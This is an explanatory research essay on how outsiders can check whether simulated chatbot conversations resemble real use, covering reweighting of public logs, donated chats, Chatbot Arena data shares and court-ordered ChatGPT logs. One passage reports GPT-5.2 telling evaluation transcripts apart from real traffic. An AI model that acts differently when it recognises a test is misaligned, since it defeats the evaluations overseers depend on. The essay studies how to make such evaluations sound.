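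*PowerBench* (2026), a study of bias in language models, weighted 24 models by how much people used them. One model received 40% of the weight, which reduced the effective sample to the equivalent of 5.3 equally weighted models. The paper therefore reports its results with equal weights, with usage weights, and with usage weights but without the dominant model. A realism study could also report its results under several weightings. In the example, reporting both 0.84% and 0.42% would show readers how much the answer depends on the target shares.

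The target should be chosen as carefully as the weights are calculated, because it determines which question the estimate answers. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) makes this point about its own use of the method, to estimate how many web pages contain AI-written text. Weighting WildChat to Claude's mix of tasks, for example, would answer a different question from weighting it to ChatGPT's. Census figures would be a poor target in both cases. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), a survey of 1,999 AI users, explains that weighting such a sample to match all adults would make it resemble people who don't use AI.

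When a company publishes separate shares for language and task, researchers can use *raking*, a survey method that adjusts the weights to match one attribute, then the other, and repeats until both match. Raking keeps the log's association between language and task. If Spanish speakers in the log seldom ask about code, the weighted log will still have few Spanish-speaking programmers, even if the product has many.

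Companies with their own traffic can use weights more safely, because they set each conversation's chance of selection and can draw at random within each category. Williams and colleagues suggest using this control to sample more of the conversations where a model is likely to misbehave.

### Conversations that the log lacks

Suppose 10 of the 72 points in the target's "other" category are emotional-support chats, which the log does not contain, and the model fails in 2% of them. The true failure rate is then

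0.01 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 4 + 0.62 × 0.3 + 0.10 × 2 = 0.59%

No weighting of this log can reveal that. The weighted estimate is still 0.42%, and the usual 95% interval for 10,000 conversations is 0.27% to 0.57%, which excludes the true rate.

Researchers can often notice such a gap by comparing the aggregate analysis with the log, category by category. They can then limit their claim to the conversations the log covers, or calculate a range for the overall rate. If the missing 10% could fail at any rate from 0% to 5%, the overall rate would be between 0.39% and 0.89%, a wide range that, unlike the interval, includes the true rate.

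### Categories and labels that do not match

A log and an aggregate analysis can use the same name for different categories. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella labelled donated conversations using OpenAI's three intent categories, asking, doing and expressing, but changed the definition of expressing. OpenAI counts a message as expressing if it seeks neither information nor a completed task. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella required it to share emotions, statements or reflections, and put the rest in a new "other" category. Weighting their data to OpenAI's published share of expressing would therefore match their narrower category to OpenAI's broader one.

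They also checked the labels against one researcher's judgement of 194 conversations. Agreement was good on whether a conversation was for work, coursework or personal use (kappa = 0.82) but weaker on intent (0.55). The classifier found 78% of the expressing conversations, but only 35% of the conversations it labelled as expressing were labelled correctly. If those rates hold generally, a labelled share of 20% corresponds to a true share of about 9% (0.20 × 0.35 ÷ 0.78).

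Even modest labelling errors can undo much of a correction. Suppose that in the worked example, before the emotional-support chats are added, the classifier mislabels a fifth of boundary-testing chats as "other". This moves 3 of the 15 percentage points that boundary-testing chats make up in the log into "other", and raises the apparent failure rate of "other" from 0.3% to 0.59%. Because "other" has the largest weight, the weighted estimate rises from 0.42% to 0.63%.

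Using the same classifier on the target is good practice for comparing shares, but it barely helps here because the log contains many more misclassified boundary-testing chats than the target does. The estimate would be 0.62%. Reading a random sample of the log's "other" conversations would be a better safeguard.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than a check by people. Potts and Sudhof had two models judge whether and how WildChat conversations had failed. The models' agreement (kappa) was 0.62 when they read the transcripts. It rose to 0.84 when they read only a short report of signals, such as user frustration, that other model runs had found in each turn. But both models received the same report, so an error in it could mislead both.

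### The same task in a different conversation

Two sets of conversations with the same mix of topics can still differ in tone, user persistence and length. A coding conversation where the user gives up after one wrong answer can have the same topic label as one where the user argues for 20 turns.

Mehri and colleagues gave simulated users the same goals as real WildChat users. The simulated users came fairly close to the real ones in what they requested and the background they gave, but differed more in communication style and in what they did with each message, such as confirming something or adding information. Although the study compared simulated users with real ones rather than two groups of people, it shows how much behaviour can vary when the task is fixed.

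In the same study, WildChat users with similar goals behaved very similarly, so matching by task may work well within one log. Comparing WildChat users with ShareChat users who had similar goals would test whether it also works across sources.

Conversation length can differ greatly even among people who use chatbots equally often. *Bowling with ChatGPT* compares the histories of 300 ChatGPT users with those of 300 WildChat users, all with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. The two groups had similar numbers of conversations, 138,231 and 125,495, but the ChatGPT users averaged 6.0 turns per conversation and the WildChat users 2.6. Some of the gap may come from differences in tasks, or from automated scripts among WildChat's heaviest users. Weighting users by how often they used the chatbot would not have closed the gap.

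If a company publishes the lengths of its conversations, researchers can weight by length too. But a sample of 10,000 conversations from WildChat's first full release would contain only about 370 with more than ten turns, and any conclusion about long conversations would depend on those 370, however large their weights.

No published study appears to have reweighted a chatbot log to match a company's published usage shares and then checked the result. Williams and colleagues mention no weights in OpenAI's WildChat test, and OpenAI could add them with little extra work. If weighting by task brought the average error close to that of the forecasts from private conversations, outsiders would have good reason to use the method.

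### Asking people for their conversations

Researchers can also recruit people and ask for their chat histories, a method called *data donation*. ChatGPT lets users export their complete history. Donors had most of these conversations before hearing about the study, so they had less reason than WildChat's visitors to behave differently for researchers. They may still delete embarrassing chats before exporting.

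The main weakness of donated logs is that many people decline to donate. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) draws on a donation study in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada that recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Of 4,600 people screened, 2,884 had used ChatGPT often enough and for long enough to qualify. Only 767 of them (27%) completed the study and donated their history.

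The researchers later asked the 767 donors for a second file, a record of the paid studies they had done, and 425 (55%) provided it. These 425 people had a median of 0.252 ChatGPT conversations a day, compared with 0.259 for the other 342. The similar medians are reassuring about the second request, but everyone in the comparison had already donated once. The 2,117 eligible people who did not donate could be quite different. For example, if emotional-support chats were 5% of conversations among donors and 10% among non-donors, the true share would be about 8.7%, assuming both groups chatted equally often. Comparing the 425 with the 342 would not reveal that difference.

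Conversations from paid participants may also include an unusual task, because some workers messaged ChatGPT about a paid study while taking part in it. About 80% of the workers analysed had messaged ChatGPT, on any subject, during at least one paid study, though this happened in only 1.76% of their studies.

Researchers who survey everyone before asking for conversations can compare donors with people who decline. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 237 of 1,131 surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, donated their chats (21%). The study used a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of donating and adjusts the main result for unmeasured traits that could affect both donating and the outcome. The correction relies on assumptions that researchers can't fully test with the data. *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026) also recorded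 refusals. People in Switzerland tried a chatbot about ballot initiatives and then decided whether to donate their questions.

Character.AI users who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being in both the survey and the analysis of donated chats. Heavier use was associated with higher well-being in the survey, but not in the analysis of donated chats. Selection could explain the difference, but so could the much smaller number of donors or the different way of measuring companionship.

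People seem much more willing to answer questions about chatbots than to share their conversations. *LLMs for health* (2026) reports that 80.7% of the 1,720 people invited from a Dutch panel responded. The study collected only questionnaires, so it could provide target shares for users' ages or education but no conversations for a baseline.

Another option is to recruit a panel and have its members talk to a chatbot. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) recruited 1,510 people through Prolific to match US adults in gender, race and age, but 58.7% had at least a four-year degree, compared with 33.6% of US adults. Participants discussed assigned decisions for up to four minutes. These conversations can show how people word a request, but the researchers chose the topics and the maximum length.

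As of early December 2026, no donation study of chatbot histories appears to have a representative sample. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's participants were volunteers from an online work site, and *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) reused their chat histories to assess ChatGPT's answers to health questions. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) used campus flyers to recruit 36 US undergraduates. In *Can We Get Rid of Bias?*, Hase and Haim tested whether better survey design could reduce bias in donation studies, but both experiments also used convenience samples.

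GESIS's *Digital technologies and sampling* describes a German panel that recruited 800 members through a national survey with a random sample and 1,768 through adverts on Meta's platforms. The panel collects survey answers and web-browsing data, but not chats. If this panel, or one like it, also collected chatbot histories, researchers could measure how far volunteers differ from a random sample.

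Even an unrepresentative set of donated chats could fill a gap in a public log. In the worked example, a researcher could give donated emotional-support chats 10% of the total weight. The estimate would then be close to the true 0.59%, as long as the donors' chats failed about as often as other people's.

### Trying several logs

Repeating an analysis on logs with different users shows whether a conclusion depends on a single log. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) ran the same classifier on English conversations from ShareChat and WildChat to measure how often users question or dispute a chatbot's claims. Users did so after 30.3% of the relevant replies in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat.

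Suppose simulated users question 10% of replies. That seems too low whichever log is used for comparison. If they questioned 28%, they would seem too trusting compared with one log and too suspicious compared with the other. The combined rate of 28.7% would not settle the matter. It is closer to ShareChat's rate only because ShareChat supplied 68% of the replies.

Other claims hold for one log but not another. The median conversation has two turns in ShareChat, while Yan and colleagues report a median of one for both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. A simulation with two-turn conversations would therefore look typical compared with ShareChat but too long compared with the other two.

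The logs also need to be independent. After removing exact duplicates, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* found that 758,979 conversations in the later WildChat release were also in the first one. If both releases give the same result, that is partly because they contain many of the same conversations. Logs that share no conversations can still have the same gaps. If WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat all contain few long conversations with people in distress, their agreement provides little support for a claim about those people.

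## Unequal access to conversation data and who can check a realism claim

Researchers can filter a public log, reweight it and add donated chats, but they need production traffic to measure how closely the result matches real use of the product. Only the company that runs the AI has that traffic, and it benefits if its tests look realistic. When nobody else can repeat the comparison, readers can't check the company's claim.

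### Who can see which conversations

| Who | What they can see | What they can show to others |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Recent production traffic, within the company's privacy rules | Percentages and descriptions, seldom transcripts |
| Outside researchers whom a company has approved | Aggregate answers to questions they wrote | Those answers |
| Academics and other outsiders | Public logs, donated chats and published statistics | Transcripts from public logs |
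| Competitors | Traffic to their own products, and prompts sent to their models on shared test sites | Whatever their own rules allow |
| Parties to a lawsuit | Logs that a court orders a company to hand over | Only what the court allows |

Even an AI company's staff can't see all of its users' conversations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a way to detect misuse by businesses while storing their data in cloud infrastructure they control. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. Its researchers probably won't be able to use those conversations as a baseline, so only the customers could check whether a simulated lawyer or nurse is realistic.

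### Two baselines that give opposite answers

Outsiders can only partly check OpenAI's claim about the realism of replayed conversations. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each was ordinary use or a test. The model classified 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from every standard evaluation they tried. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. This is strong evidence that replaying is more realistic than the usual tests. An outsider could repeat the part that uses public tests, but not the classification of real ChatGPT conversations.

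The figure would probably be different for a public log such as LMSYS-Chat-1M. Williams and colleagues noticed that the real conversations mistaken for tests mostly involved people informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. People trying out models are common in LMSYS-Chat-1M, so GPT-5.2 would probably classify more of those conversations as tests.

Suppose a model classifies 5% of a company's traffic, 15% of a public log and 10% of a set of simulated conversations as tests. The company would conclude that the simulations look like tests twice as often as real conversations do, while an academic using the log would conclude that they look like tests less often. The academic can't repeat the company's comparison, and although the company can repeat the academic's, this would only confirm how the simulations compare with conversations from the log's volunteers, not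 whether they resemble those of another company's users.

Academic baselines are easier to inspect but often small. Ahlqvist and colleagues measured realism win rates against 20 WildChat conversations and 20 Claude Code sessions from research fellows. They released their methods for improving realism, so others can repeat the WildChat part. Suppose that, in a set of audits, win rates against individual real transcripts have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 20 transcripts, the standard error from the choice of transcripts alone would be 20 / √20, or about 4.5 points. A reported win rate of 26% could then easily have been 18% or 34% with a different 20 transcripts. Comparing two methods against the same 20 transcripts is safer, but the result still applies only to the kind of users who produced those transcripts.

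### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

On 26 August 2026, Anthropic announced that three outside groups had used Clio to study their own research questions with its production traffic. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab studied how people divide work with Claude. Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab studied how people feel while using it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much time coding agents save. Anthropic chose these groups because they had expertise it lacked and because it already knew and trusted them.

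The work began in February 2026. Each group wrote its questions, and Anthropic's staff helped phrase them so the system could answer them. Anthropic first ran the questions on WildChat, where the researchers could compare the answers with the conversations. After a legal and privacy review, it ran the final versions on about 250,000 private conversations for each group. The researchers received counts and descriptions of clusters, but no transcripts. They had about 60 days to analyse the results.

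Anthropic's contracts let it review the groups' work only for user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. This meaningfully protected the groups' freedom to publish findings that embarrassed the company, although "confidential information" and "research accuracy" could be interpreted broadly. Anthropic says it requested corrections only to descriptions of its method. But its Societal Impacts team made the final decision on which data to share, and Anthropic also paid for the runs. Nothing in its account suggests that it suppressed an unwelcome result, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had.

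Anthropic has published the exact outputs the groups received, so anyone can check the groups' interpretations. For example, the Stanford group found that in over half of conversations, people handed Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. Researchers could ask the same questions about simulated conversations and compare the shares, but they couldn't check whether Claude had labelled the real conversations correctly.

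The trial runs on WildChat also showed how selection bias can undermine a method's validation. Anthropic reports that some questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Anthropic's researchers normally refine their questions over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't correct bad questions this way with Claude data, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

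The privacy audit by Imperial College London does not fill this gap, because the auditors looked for ways to identify users, not for errors in the descriptions. Anthropic gave them the clusters, a document describing the threats it wanted to prevent, and $1,000 of Claude credits. In that document, planting conversations to make a topic look more common counts as a problem for research quality, not privacy.

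Anthropic believes this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data. If so, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had no public equivalent before August 2026. Outsiders can read OpenAI's usage figures, Google's analysis of image requests and the study of Microsoft's Copilot, but these publications don't let them investigate questions that the companies would not have asked.

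Anthropic is inviting more researchers to express interest but has not decided how far to expand the programme, which was slow and took a lot of staff time. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR has since gained wider access and can use Anthropic's internal systems for safety reviews. This access may not include users' conversations, since Anthropic says that even its employees don't see raw conversations through Clio.

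### How Chatbot Arena's data was shared

Companies can also have unequal access to conversations that members of the public provide for free. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million comparisons of 243 models on Chatbot Arena, the part of the LMSYS-Chat-1M site where visitors choose between two replies. They estimated each company's share of the data by counting the comparisons that included its models. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) received 29.7% between them. Together, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic received 62.8%, which was 68 times the combined share of leading academic and nonprofit labs.

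Some of this inequality came from how the site connected to models. A company that ran its own model received every prompt sent to that model, while a developer whose model ran on someone else's servers could often request only 20% of the data involving it. Companies could also collect more prompts by entering several unreleased versions of a model at once. When Singh and colleagues tried this, their share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three.

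Recent data is especially valuable because the site's users change. The share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A company receiving live prompts could see this change, but a researcher relying on LMSYS-Chat-1M has no data after August 2023.

To measure the benefit of Arena data, Singh and colleagues also trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the Arena. On a test made from Arena prompts, the version with none beat another model 23.5% of the time, and the version with 70% did so 49.9% of the time. Scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly. Similarly, a simulated user trained on recent Arena prompts could do very well against an Arena baseline without being a more realistic user of another product.

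Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard and had complained about how rarely those models appeared. They disclose this interest. The data shares they report are estimates, but the differences are too large for small errors to explain.

### What companies publish about usage

Most companies publish too little about usage for outsiders to check a baseline. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, and usage data was among the topics on which they disclosed least. One question was whether the company publishes a representative, anonymised dataset that sorts users' requests into categories, which anyone reweighting a public log would need.

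The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but Wan and colleagues also changed many of the questions and added companies with low scores, so the drop doesn't prove that companies became more secretive. Scores also fell at companies in both editions, by 14 points at OpenAI and 5 at Anthropic, but these companies faced new questions too. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that US companies scored higher on average, partly because they disclosed more about usage. Researchers who simulate users of Chinese chatbots may therefore have even less real data to compare their simulations with.

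Publication has improved unevenly since then. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) summarises a review of company practices, which found that the public knows more than ever about usage and possible effects on jobs but does not know how common harms are. The lack of data on harms is the more serious gap for safety research, because researchers cannot check whether simulated users end up in harmful conversations as often as real users do, even though they can make that comparison for questions about spreadsheets.

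### Courts and the Digital Services Act

The largest known transfers of chatbot logs to outsiders have come through a copyright lawsuit. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and want to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the publishers first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to provide 20 million. OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of these were unrelated to the claims, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones.

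A district judge upheld the order on 5 January 2026, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the judge did so because the sample was limited to 20 million logs, OpenAI was removing identifying details, and a protective order already restricted what the publishers could do with the material. In March, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before OpenAI installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

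A realism researcher would want the millions of conversations that don't matter to the lawsuit, because they show ordinary use. But OpenAI says its access controls prevent the Times from copying or printing material that isn't directly relevant. The publishers' experts may have access to a better baseline than any academic has, but be unable to use it for research.

The two sides also disagree about selection bias. In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations so that nobody could search them, and replaced millions of the logs they had requested. They also say OpenAI redacted the rest so heavily that they were "unusable". These are allegations, not findings by the court. OpenAI says it masked private information to protect users and resisted a demand to keep chats that users had chosen to delete.

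If deleted chats were more likely to contain reproduced articles, even a random sample of the remaining chats would understate how often articles were reproduced. As of early November 2026, the court had not ruled on the main copyright questions, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request data from very large online platforms and search engines. The procedure for requesting non-public data took effect in October 2025. It covers only services that the European Commission has designated, so researchers can use it to request a chatbot's conversations only if the chatbot, or a search service it belongs to, has been designated.

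The research must also concern systemic risks in the EU, so a study of whether simulated shoppers are realistic would be unlikely to qualify, while one of whether safety tests resemble real conversations about self-harm would have a better case. A company can ask the regulator to change a data request that would expose trade secrets.

### How much access outsiders need

Privacy is the strongest argument against releasing transcripts. WildChat's visitors agreed to publication beforehand, whereas people using ChatGPT or Claude expected an ordinary product. Removing names is not enough to protect someone who describes a rare illness or pastes in a private email. In a letter that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI argued that courts would not let someone suing Google read tens of millions of people's private emails. Users may also object to access they didn't know about. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say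 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI let outside companies review conversations without consent.

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep conversations private. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes rivals using networks of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's replies and train competing models on them. Publishing millions of conversations would give those rivals similar material for free. Releasing only the users' messages would only reduce the problem, since the Arena's prompts were valuable to companies too.

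The case for wider access is that a company can choose which questions to ask about its own product and has little reason to look for failures that would embarrass it. Outsiders can't tell whether the company never calculated a missing statistic or calculated it and withheld it. Anthropic itself says real oversight requires outside researchers who ask their own questions and publish what they find.

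These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because someone outside the company can usually check a realism claim without the company publishing transcripts. The outsider needs to choose the measure, specify the sample and receive the result whatever it is. Privacy is a good reason to withhold private conversations, but a much weaker reason to withhold an aggregate result from the outsider, such as that a judge mistook simulated conversations for real ones 12% of the time.

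### Checking without releasing transcripts

A company could run outside researchers' code on its own servers. A researcher would send the company simulated conversations, a judge's prompt and a rule for sampling real conversations. The company would run the comparison and return only the realism win rate. With 2,000 independent pairs, the standard error would be about 1.1 percentage points at most. The win rate would reveal almost nothing about any one person because it combines thousands of judgements, provided the company checked that the code could return nothing else and limited repeated queries.

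The researcher would still have to trust that the company used the agreed sample. Adding public transcripts with known results would show whether the company ran the right code, but not whether it drew the right conversations. An independent auditor could check the sampling. The practical arrangements for access also matter. In the copyright case, OpenAI let the publishers search its training data on laptops in a single room in San Francisco. The News Plaintiffs complain that this took dozens of emails and calls and many cross-country trips.

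Publishing reference statistics takes less work than sharing the conversations themselves. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. Politics, public policy or social issues came up in about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai, and elections or voting in 0.51%. People asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01%, so a realistic set of 10,000 simulated US conversations from that week should contain about one such request.

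Such figures should be reported with the number of cases behind them. Requests that broke Anthropic's election rules made up about 0.002%. Even if all 250,000 conversations came from the United States, that would be only five cases, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.0006% to 0.005%.

Partnership on AI's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* recommends publishing usage by geography, sector and use case, along with total chat time. Researchers testing realism would also need the distribution of conversation lengths, how often users correct the model, and tables that combine attributes such as language and task. Outsiders could then compare many simulations with real usage without further help from the company, but only on the attributes the company had chosen to count.

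Companies can also register forecasts before a model's release and score them afterwards, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses. The hypothesis that their forecasts would beat a guess of no change failed. There was modest support for the hypothesis that their forecasts would be more accurate than ones based on deliberately difficult prompts, which was true in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). They also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic, and their audit found none.

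Registration makes it harder to hide a bad result, and the failed hypothesis suggests that it worked here. Registration doesn't reveal selection bias, because Williams and colleagues left out the same kinds of conversation, such as chats with attachments, both when they made the forecasts and when they scored them. OpenAI's staff also scored the forecasts with OpenAI's graders. An outside auditor could hold the forecasts and repeat the scoring on a sample that included the missing conversations.

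### What a checkable realism claim should state

Suppose a company reports that a judge chose the simulated conversation as the real one in 45% of pairs. Readers would need the details in this table, which uses invented figures.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | English conversations on one chatbot's free and paid consumer plans |
| Dates | 1 to 31 October 2026 |
| Exclusions | Users who opted out (12% of conversations), temporary chats (3%) and chats with attachments (9%), with no overlap |
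| Sampling unit | 5,000 conversations, each with the same chance of selection and each read to the end |
| Comparison measure | Realism win rate, with the judge model named and its prompt published |
| Who held the real data | The company, which ran a judge's prompt written by outside researchers |
| What an outsider could rerun | The same simulations and judge on WildChat, but not on the company's traffic |

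Readers who know that the company excluded 24% of conversations can calculate how far off the 45% win rate could be for a wider population. If the simulations would never have won against the excluded conversations, the win rate for all English consumer conversations would be 0.76 × 45%, or about 34%. If they would always have won, it would be about 58%. To claim 45% for all these conversations, the company would need to find out more about the ones it excluded.

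The company should also run the same comparison on a public conversation log and publish the result. Suppose it reports a win rate of 45% on its own traffic and 38% on a stated sample of WildChat. Outsiders can repeat only the WildChat comparison. If they get 39%, they have some reason to trust the company's simulations and judge. If they get 60%, something is wrong with the simulations, the judge or the description of the method, and the 45% is in doubt too.
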